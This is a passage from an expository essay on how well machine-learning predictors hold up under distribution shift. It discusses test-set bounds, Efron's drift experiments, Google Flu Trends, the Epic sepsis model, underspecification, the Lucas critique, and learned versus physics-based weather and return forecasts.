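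Some of this theory is already useful. Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on a small model, then used a theoretical rule to carry it over to models with up to a billion weights. But Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error.

### Explaining generalisation and certifying a model

Explaining why networks generalise is a different task from certifying how accurate a particular network is. Only certifying requires a tight number, and it can be done without an explanation. When Zhang and colleagues tested their two Inception networks, they learned that one was right 86% of the time and the other 10%, but they could not tell why from the scores.

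For certification, a held-out test is usually much better than a bound computed from training data, because it doesn't have to account for all the other predictors that training might have selected. The description-length formula accounts for them with the term ln 1/P(h). In a held-out test, the predictor is fixed before anyone looks at the test cases, so we can set P(h) = 1, which makes this term zero and leaves only Hoeffding's margin.

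Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, try to certify unaltered networks without this drawback. They divide the possible inputs into regions, count the training cases in each, and add an amount based on those counts to the training error. For a large image classifier with an error of 20% on validation images, they report a guarantee of 30%. Zhang's experiment gives a strong reason to doubt this guarantee, because the added amount does not depend on the network or on whether the labels are real. The same formula would certify a network that had memorised random ImageNet labels and was wrong on 99.9% of new images, so it cannot be valid for networks fitted to the cases it uses. It would be valid on cases held out from training, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller margin there, 0.6 points for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

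Bounds computed from training data are most attractive when there are too few cases to hold some out for testing, but that is also when they are weakest. If the hospital holds out 1,000 of its 5,000 discharges, it can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the test error. A description-length bound on all 5,000 would give the same margin above the training error only if the predictor could be described in 17 bits, about two typed characters.

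## How a good test score fails when conditions change

If a predictor gets 2% of 10,000 test cases wrong, Hoeffding's margin puts its true error below 3.4%. That figure holds for new cases from the same source as the test cases. Hospitals take in different patients over the years, buy new equipment and change their treatments, so their new cases may come from a different source than the test cases did. Statisticians call any such difference distribution shift.

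### What can change

Two things determine a distribution of cases: how common each combination of inputs is, p(x), and the chance of each outcome given those inputs, p(y | x).

Sometimes only p(x) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a readmission tool is wrong about 10% of patients under 75 and 30% of older ones. If a fifth of the patients are in the older group, its error rate is 14%. If a care home opens nearby and that share rises to half, the error rate becomes 20%, even though the tool is as accurate as before within each age group. The hospital could have predicted this by reweighting its old test results, as long as the new patients in each group resembled those in the test, but it could not have done so for a group the test never included.

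Another change is label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but the patients with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the patients who will return and 20% of the rest. If 15% of patients return, the tool makes 90 correct flags and 170 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so 35% of flagged patients return. If only 5% return, it makes 30 correct flags and 190 false alarms, so 14% of flagged patients return. The AUC stays the same, and the error rate improves slightly, from 23% to 21%. A hospital that knows the new rate can correct the predicted chances with Bayes' rule.

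In concept drift, p(y | x) itself changes. Suppose the hospital starts sending nurses to visit everyone who had a long stay. A long stay may then no longer mean a high risk of returning. The inputs look the same as before, so nobody can detect the change until the outcomes arrive 30 days later. Nobody can correct for it using old data either, unless they know how the visits affect the risk.

These kinds overlap in practice. Label shift, for example, also changes the chance of returning for a patient with given measurements.

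### A few unfamiliar cases

A small shift can do a lot of damage to a very accurate predictor. Suppose a predictor has a true error of 2% on the kind of cases it was tested on, but 5% of the cases it meets in use are unlike any of them. Nothing in the test limits its error on those cases, so it could get all of them wrong:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

The error rate has more than tripled. If the predictor did no better than a coin flip on the unfamiliar cases, the total error rate would be 4.4%. If it got every unfamiliar case wrong, the original error rate would double once those cases made up about 2% of the total. A larger test set would not help, because it would still contain only familiar cases.

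There is a general limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

"The predictor is wrong" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance:

|R_P[f] − R_Q[f]| ≤ d(P, Q)

In the example, the unfamiliar cases make up 5% of Q and never occur under P, so the distance is 0.05. The limit on the new error rate is therefore 7%, almost exactly the worst case.

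Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that classical guarantees of this type allow accuracy to vary widely unless the distance is small. The distance is also very hard to know beforehand, because estimating it takes cases from the new source with their outcomes, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. With many inputs, the distance can be large for harmless reasons. If a new camera brightens every picture slightly, it may never produce a picture that the old one could have taken. The distance is then 1 and the limit allows any error rate, even if the brightening would not change any of a good classifier's answers.

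The inequality is more informative in reverse, for inferring the distance from a measured drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 11 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, so the distance between the old and new images was at least about 0.1. This could be calculated only after the models had been tested on the new images.

### Splitting by date

In Efron's data on gene activity and prostate cancer, dividing the 102 men differently was enough to ruin an excellent score. A random forest fitted to a random half of the men made only one error on the other 51, an error rate of 2%. After 100 random splits, Efron considered 3.7% a better estimate of that rate.

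He then fitted a forest to the 51 men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on the 51 with the highest. It made 12 errors, or 24%. He also tried boosting, which adds up many small trees, choosing each one to improve on the sum of those before it. Boosting made two errors on the random split and 14, or 28%, on the split by ID number. Both splits put 26 patients and 25 healthy men in each half, so a change in the frequency of cancer cannot explain the difference. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain it, since the worst random split produced seven errors.

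Efron suspects that the ID numbers follow the order in which the men joined the study, and that small differences in method arose over time. The evidence is incomplete. One of the main patterns in the healthy men's gene activity rose with ID number, but he found no such trend among the patients.

To show how drift could produce such a result, Efron constructed an artificial data set. One subject arrives each day for 400 days, alternating between a treatment group and a control group, and the program has to predict each subject's group from measurements of 200 genes. A gene differs between the groups only during active episodes, which last 30 days and occur once per gene on average. In each episode, the gene reads high for one group, chosen at random, and low for the other.

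On a typical day, about 15 of the 200 genes are active. When Efron tested a random forest on 80 randomly chosen days, its error was 19%, because its training data included most of the days around each test day, and those days showed which genes were active and in which direction. When he trained it on the first 320 days and tested it on the last 80, its error was 45%, not much better than guessing. Any episode of gene activity under way on day 320 ends by day 349, so what the forest had learned was no help in the last 50 days.

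Efron writes that choosing a test set at random "is guaranteed to hide any drift effects." Even if the laboratory's methods changed during the study, a random split puts men from every period into both the training and test sets. The test score therefore fairly estimates the error on more men from the same mix of periods, but a clinic would use the predictor on men who come later. Efron says he would worry about recommending his rule, despite its 2% test error, to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

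Splitting the data by date imitates use on future data better than splitting it at random, but it tests the predictor only against the one change that happened to occur in the data.

### Are complicated predictors more fragile?

Efron also had a second year of records for newborn babies from the African facility. A logistic regression had a cross-validated error of 20% on the first year's 812 babies and an error of 22% on the second year's 246. When he refitted it to the second year, the new coefficients were fairly similar to the original ones, with a correlation of 0.79.

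Efron suggests that forests and boosting may be more prone to drift because they pool many weak clues, which may come and go more easily than the few strong ones that traditional methods look for. He calls this a "reasonable conjecture (but no more than that)", and his examples do little to prove it. The logistic regression used 11 inputs, chosen from 81 after discussions with doctors, to predict deaths among babies, while the forest used 6,033 genes to detect cancer in men. With 246 babies, the margin of error on the 22% is about five points, so the real increase could have been zero or seven points. Efron does not report how a forest did on the second year's babies, which would have been the natural comparison.

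Combining many clues could also make a predictor sturdier, because losing one hardly matters. When Efron deleted all the genes a random forest had used, a new forest trained on the remaining genes predicted just as well. But this protection disappears if a single change in the laboratory shifts the measurements of thousands of genes at once.

Two of the best-known failures in real use, at any rate, involved a linear model and a logistic regression.

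### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. The official measure, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* says the service was attractive because its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures.

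Google's engineers chose about 40 queries that closely matched the CDC's past figures from the weekly counts for 50 million common queries. They fitted a linear model relating the log-odds that a doctor visit was for a flu-like illness to the log-odds that a search was flu-related. Some searches matched only because they also rise in winter, such as those about high school basketball, which the engineers had to remove. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that they also held out one flu season as a test. The model did about as well on that season as on the others, which suggested that it had not overfitted.

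A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. Until then, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures. From March to August 2009 the correlation was 0.29, even though Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of exceptional media attention. It recovered to 0.92 for the rest of the year, but the estimates were now much too low, with a typical error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic. The correlation did not reveal this second failure because it measures only whether two series rise and fall together.

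People's searches had changed. Nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than expected given the amount of flu. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different terms when they fall ill in summer. They also cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would change the CDC's figures too. In either case, a given volume of searches no longer corresponded to the same number of visits, so this was concept drift.

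Testing on the held-out season followed the lesson of Efron's experiments, which is to test on a separate period. The test gave no warning because all five years of data contained only ordinary seasonal flu.

Google refitted the model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu. The new version had a correlation of 0.95 for the first wave, but that wave was part of its training data. It did well in the second wave too, and Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote that this gave them more confidence in future estimates.

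In the winter of 2012–13, however, the model greatly overestimated flu, at one point giving more than double the actual level, and put the peak three weeks late. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate. According to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, the usual explanations were that news coverage had prompted people to search and that the model could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Google had also begun to suggest related search terms to users, which changed the search behaviour its model relied on. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

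### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, damages the organs and is easier to treat when doctors recognise it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

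*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study, checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert level used in the study, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the sepsis cases, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and alerts are most useful in such cases.

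Much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's comes from how each measured sepsis, rather than from the model's move to a new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic's test may have been accurate for the outcome it measured, but the hospital needed to predict a different one.

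The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in external studies. Those studies may have differed in their methods. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

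Their study mainly aimed to test a second version, which Epic released in 2022. The original was a penalised logistic regression, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that its coefficients were the same everywhere. The new version uses boosted trees, and each health system tunes it on its own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues found that it beat the original at all four health systems.

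| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC of new version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic changed the method, the definition of sepsis and the local tuning all at once, so the improvement does not show that boosted trees transfer to a new hospital better than logistic regression. Wong and colleagues could not test the new version without tuning. Even with tuning, performance still differed between hospitals. The model seems to work better on infections that patients bring with them than on those they acquire during a long stay, and the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs are specialist centres with more complicated patients.

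The table also shows why a hospital cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but sepsis is so rare there that only a fifth of the flagged visits involved it.

Using a predictor can change the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because the hospitals had previously used alerts from the old version and the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same.

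### Shortcuts

Wong and colleagues suggest that the original model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order is an excellent clue to sepsis in old records but little help to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis.

Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. It predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink in the photographs recorded their diagnoses. A clinic would use the network before anyone had made a diagnosis, when there would be no ink.

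This mistake raises the network's score on a held-out test, because photographs set aside at random have ink on them too. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't otherwise show, so even the best possible predictor for those photographs would use it. Training on more data of the same kind would make the network rely on the ink more. The remedy is to remove the ink, or to test on photographs without any.

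### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

In other cases the shortcut and the right rule fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect, and D'Amour and colleagues studied its consequences when conditions change.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model that is exactly right. Infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately. If infections grow by about 10% a day, β = 0.2 and D = 10 days fit the early data just as well as β = 0.5 and D = 2.5 days. With the first pair, about 15% of the population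 is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 2%. A learning program will return one pair or the other depending on arbitrary details such as its starting values. Epidemiologists need outside evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious, to choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on ordinary images, artificially corrupted images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings.

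| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger network: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

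The 50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their accuracy varied about 24 times as much, and the copies that had done slightly better on ordinary images were not reliably better on pixelated ones. Someone who trained one copy and tested it only on ordinary images could not have known how well it would do on pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

Still, underspecification explains only a small part of this failure. Accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points on average and differed by only a few points between copies, because all 50 networks had learned to rely on features that pixelation destroys.

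D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Two copies predicted risk almost equally accurately for the four familiar cameras but behaved quite differently on the new one. However, only 287 photographs came from the new camera.

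Linear models have the same problem. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a linear score for predicting eye pressure can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores from British volunteers' data, choosing different variants from each correlated group. The scores did about equally well on other British volunteers, but their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between a score's results on the two groups was only 0.14.

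They recommend testing directly for the behaviour that matters in use, for example by scoring each group of patients separately, testing on images from another camera, or changing a detail of an input that should not affect the prediction and checking whether it does. These tests work only for changes that somebody has thought of.

Disagreement between copies can serve as a warning. Pairs of the ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 25% of ordinary images from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on 51% of the ObjectNet images. Measuring disagreement does not require the right answers, so a hospital could do it before it knows any patients' outcomes. But copies that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers.

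### When the old test still predicts the new score

So far, test scores look like a poor guide to performance under new conditions. The strongest counterevidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on an ordinary held-out test with its accuracy on data from a different source.

In most of their comparisons, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on a line after both were rescaled with the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. The line accounted for over 99% of the variation among 1,060 models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and among 219 models on a rebuilt ImageNet test. It accounted for 98% in a comparison split by date, like Efron's. There, 162 models learned to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and were tested on images from 2016 to 2018, with accuracy measured in the region of the world where each model did worst.

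Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model of skill and difficulty that predicts this pattern. In the model, the rescaled accuracy on any test is a linear function of the predictor's skill, so the rescaled accuracies on two tests are linear functions of each other. Limits based on total variation distance allow the pattern but give no reason to expect it.

Training for longer, using more data or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks. So for images of this kind, there is no sign that complicated predictors lose more accuracy than simple ones with the same original accuracy, which Efron's conjecture might lead us to expect.

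This is consistent with the failures above, because the line usually runs well below equality, so accuracy still falls. Finding the line requires testing some models on labelled cases from the new source. It is mainly the models' ranking that carries over, so a developer who has no data from the new setting should usually choose the model with the best score on the ordinary test.

These results are compatible with those from the 50 networks whose ordinary scores did not predict their scores on corrupted images. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were tied. The larger network in the table above beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary images and also beat it on every other test. An ordinary test can show which of two models is better under new conditions when the gap between them is wide, but it may be useless when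 the gap is narrow.

The linear relationship is also less reliable for some kinds of shift. It became much weaker when Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images. On photographs of wild animals from cameras in new places, models trained first on ImageNet followed one line, while models trained from scratch followed another much more loosely. Because the relationship can depend on the training data, it is risky to apply these 2021 results to today's largest models, which learn from far broader data than most of the models in that study.

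The worst exception was Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images in which a model has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues tested models on patches from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models that were right 95% of the time on the ordinary test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

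A hospital that received one of these models could not have told from the 95% score which kind it had. It could have found out by testing the model on only 200 labelled patches drawn independently from its own patients. Hoeffding's margin for that sample is just under 10 points, which is small enough to tell 50% from 95%.

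## Whether models built on theory hold up better under change

A hospital with 200 labelled cases of its own can test a predictor on them. But people often need a prediction before any such cases exist, and Cox thought that in that situation they need some understanding of the underlying process. The reasoning is that a good theory describes things that stay fixed when circumstances change, while a fitted correlation may depend on things that change.

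If a hospital starts sending nurses to everyone who had a long stay, the effect depends on why these patients used to come back. If they were too weak to manage their medicines at home, a hospital that knew this could predict that the visits would lower the risk. It could not have predicted this from the old correlation between long stays and returns alone. But if the theory about medicines was wrong and the patients came back because of infections caught on the ward, the visits would change little, and the correlation would predict returns better than the theory.

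### Lucas on economic policy

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave the best-known version of the argument. Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. He wrote such a model as

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y_t describes the economy in period t, x_t includes the government's policy, ε_t is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put in new values of x and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ describes people's behaviour, which depends on the policies they expect. If the government follows a new rule, θ will change too.

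One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and capital costs the firm 14% a year, then using the machine for a year costs 29. A permanent credit of 10% makes all machines 10% cheaper, whether new or used, so the yearly cost falls by 2.9. If firms instead expect the credit to last only one year, a firm that buys now pays 90, which grows to 102.6 with the cost of capital, and ends the year with a machine worth 85. The year costs the firm 17.6, a saving of 11.4, so the temporary credit is nearly four times as strong a reason to buy this year as the permanent one.

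The standard estimates treated every tax change as permanent, although governments use temporary credits to fight recessions. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year and then disappears for five years on average. He put its effect at about 4.5 times the standard estimate, partly because firms delay purchases until the credit returns.

Lucas acknowledged the "unquestioned success" of fitted models in forecasting over short periods, which he attributed partly to constant refitting and to corrections whenever recent errors ran in one direction. He argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. He proposed modelling the decisions of firms and households, and deriving from them how the models' parameters, θ, depend on the policy rule. He expected this to work only for rules that people understand.

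The remedy also requires the economist to describe those decisions correctly. Lucas's figure of 4.5 assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought it would be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports a deeper objection, that the strategy Lucas developed with Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own critique. People in such a model are supposed to anticipate whatever affects them, yet the economist changes the policy rule as if nobody could have expected the change.

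Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but economists cannot rerun a decade under a different policy, so this dispute is hard to settle with data.

### Weather forecasts from physics and from data

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for the motion, heat and moisture of air to calculate how each cell changes. It has to approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud. Better observations, physics and computers have added roughly a day of useful forecast per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a systematic review.

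Most learned weather models contain none of these equations. Developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to forecast later times.

Learned models now forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs what many consider the leading physics-based model, put a learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the centre's physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and lead times. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations that together show how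 uncertain the forecast is. The learned model was significantly more accurate in 99.2% of comparisons, and at five days ahead its advantage amounted to about 27 hours of extra warning.

These tests use data from later years than the training data, a practice Efron's experiments support. But ordinary days dominate their averages, and the argument for theory is that it helps on unprecedented days.

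### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979 to 2017 record for that calendar month. Those years supplied most of the AI models' training data. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind.

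Over the whole year, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. But on record-breaking events, HRES beat all of them at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the equations of physics let HRES extrapolate where the learned models cannot.

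Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the two kinds of forecast were made for different purposes. Suppose the old record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 40°C and a 70% chance of reaching 34°C. Developers trained the learned models to minimise squared error, so their best single forecast is the average, 35.8°C. They would never predict a record on such days, although 30% of those days break one. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it would predict 40°C on about 30% of them.

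This explains why the learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. It does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors when a record did occur. On the days that reached 40°C, the average is wrong by 4.2 degrees. A simulation that came out at 40°C on a random 30% of those days would have a larger typical error, 5.0 degrees. HRES therefore seems to have contained some information about the records that the learned models lacked.

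Comparing forecasts of the same type avoids the problem. Wessel and colleagues tested two newer learned models, which also produce ensembles, on heat over land in 2022. They also included the physics-based ensemble after a simple statistical correction, which uses its past errors to adjust its average and spread. In the table, a missed record is hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. The last column shows the reduction in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

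| Ensemble | Records missed | Reduction in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 24% |

The learned ensembles beat the physics model on the kind of event where Zhang and colleagues had found physics models better. After the correction, the physics model caught most of the records it had missed, but it predicted records too often.

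The result is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on which record of past weather the forecasts are scored against. Weather centres reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, and two standard reconstructions of 2022 often disagree about where records were broken. One contains 622,799 records and the other 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. The table uses the second. Scored against the first, the same learned models lost much of their advantage and on some measures did worse than physics-based forecasts. Scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, with Brier scores 7% to 10% lower at three days. The study covers only one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation.

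### Storms stronger than any in training

London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but many other places had already been that hot. A learned model might forecast a local record by drawing on what happened elsewhere. To test whether it can forecast events more extreme than any in its training data, researchers must control what those data contain.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet, a learned weather model, could predict storms stronger than those it was trained on. A tropical cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens, so they removed every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded nearly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control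 version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different starting weights, then tested them all on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The control version did about as well as one trained on everything. Both somewhat underestimated the storms but forecast their growth fairly well. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the other two versions fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, but this version never forecast a pressure below 980. When the forecast began after a storm's pressure had already dropped below 988, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

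An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and storm paths. Sun and colleagues did not run a physics-based model for comparison, but such a model's equations do not come from a record of past hurricanes, so deleting some of those hurricanes would not affect it in this way.

FourCastNet could, however, apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data only for the western Pacific, or only for the North Atlantic, the model still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to Category 5. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour.

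In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, with as much as 60 mm of rain in 12 hours averaged over the surrounding area. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm, but two learned models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third predicted less than 33 mm. The two models may have succeeded because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

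One recent result suggests that the failure to extrapolate may not apply to every learned model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator trained without 96 of the longest and most intense storms, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the first rainfall of each of these storms and an instruction to produce an extreme one, it generated many storms in the range that the researchers had removed. This does not contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because producing plausible extreme storms on request is easier than forecasting which real storm will become extreme.

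Forecasts of strong storms have also improved quickly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that a learned ensemble placed the storm better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. The learned ensemble still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average peak wind was within 10% of the reference value. WeatherNext Cyclones seems to have largely solved this problem. Alet and colleagues report that its wind-speed forecasts beat those of a physics-based model built specifically for hurricanes. Its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was also smaller, at 230 km against 370 km for the physics-based ensemble.

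But the improvement came partly from adding the missing examples. Its developers trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as on ordinary weather, and retrained it before each test year. That is an excellent way to forecast storms like past ones, and the better forecast is what matters to most users. But the improvement doesn't show how well the model would forecast a storm unlike any in the database.

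### Thousands of parameters and twelve months of returns

In finance, data are scarce, and conditions change for a reason much like the one Lucas gave. When investors discover a pattern, they trade on it, which can remove it. Theory helps little in forecasting next month's return, so the usual alternative to a complicated model has been a simple regression with a few inputs.

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models miss much of what is predictable. It proves that models with more parameters than observations can outperform simple ones, and reports that they did so on the US stock market. One version fits thousands of parameters to only 12 months of returns.

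The method starts from a few economic measurements, such as interest rates. It takes many randomly weighted sums of these and computes the sine and cosine of each, which gives thousands of new inputs. Unlike a straight-line regression, a weighted sum of enough such waves can approximate almost any smooth curve. As in the double descent example, many settings of the weights fit the 12 months of data perfectly, and the method favours settings with small weights.

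A forecast of this kind can be useful to an investor even if it is very inaccurate. Suppose 12,000 independent inputs all matter equally. The smallest perfect fit to 12 months of data then keeps on average only 12/12,000, or 0.1%, of the real signal. The forecasts are far too small, but they have the right sign slightly more often than not. An investor who bets in proportion to the forecast can make every bet a thousand times larger. This does not change the Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that return), because both numbers grow by the same factor.

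The mathematics shows that complexity could help. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the success on real data has a much duller explanation. With so many random waves, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 past returns. The weight on each month depends on how similar its economic measurements were to the current ones. Under a heavy penalty on large coefficients, the weight is roughly proportional to

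exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two months' measurements, in suitable units. Suppose the measurements drift by half a unit a month. The similarity is then 0.88 for last month, 0.32 for three months ago and 0.01 for six months ago. The forecast is therefore mostly an average of the latest returns, so the investor buys after the market has risen. Traders call this momentum. If the measurements move twice as fast, the first two similarities fall to 0.61 and 0.01, so the forecast shrinks and the investor bets less in turbulent times.

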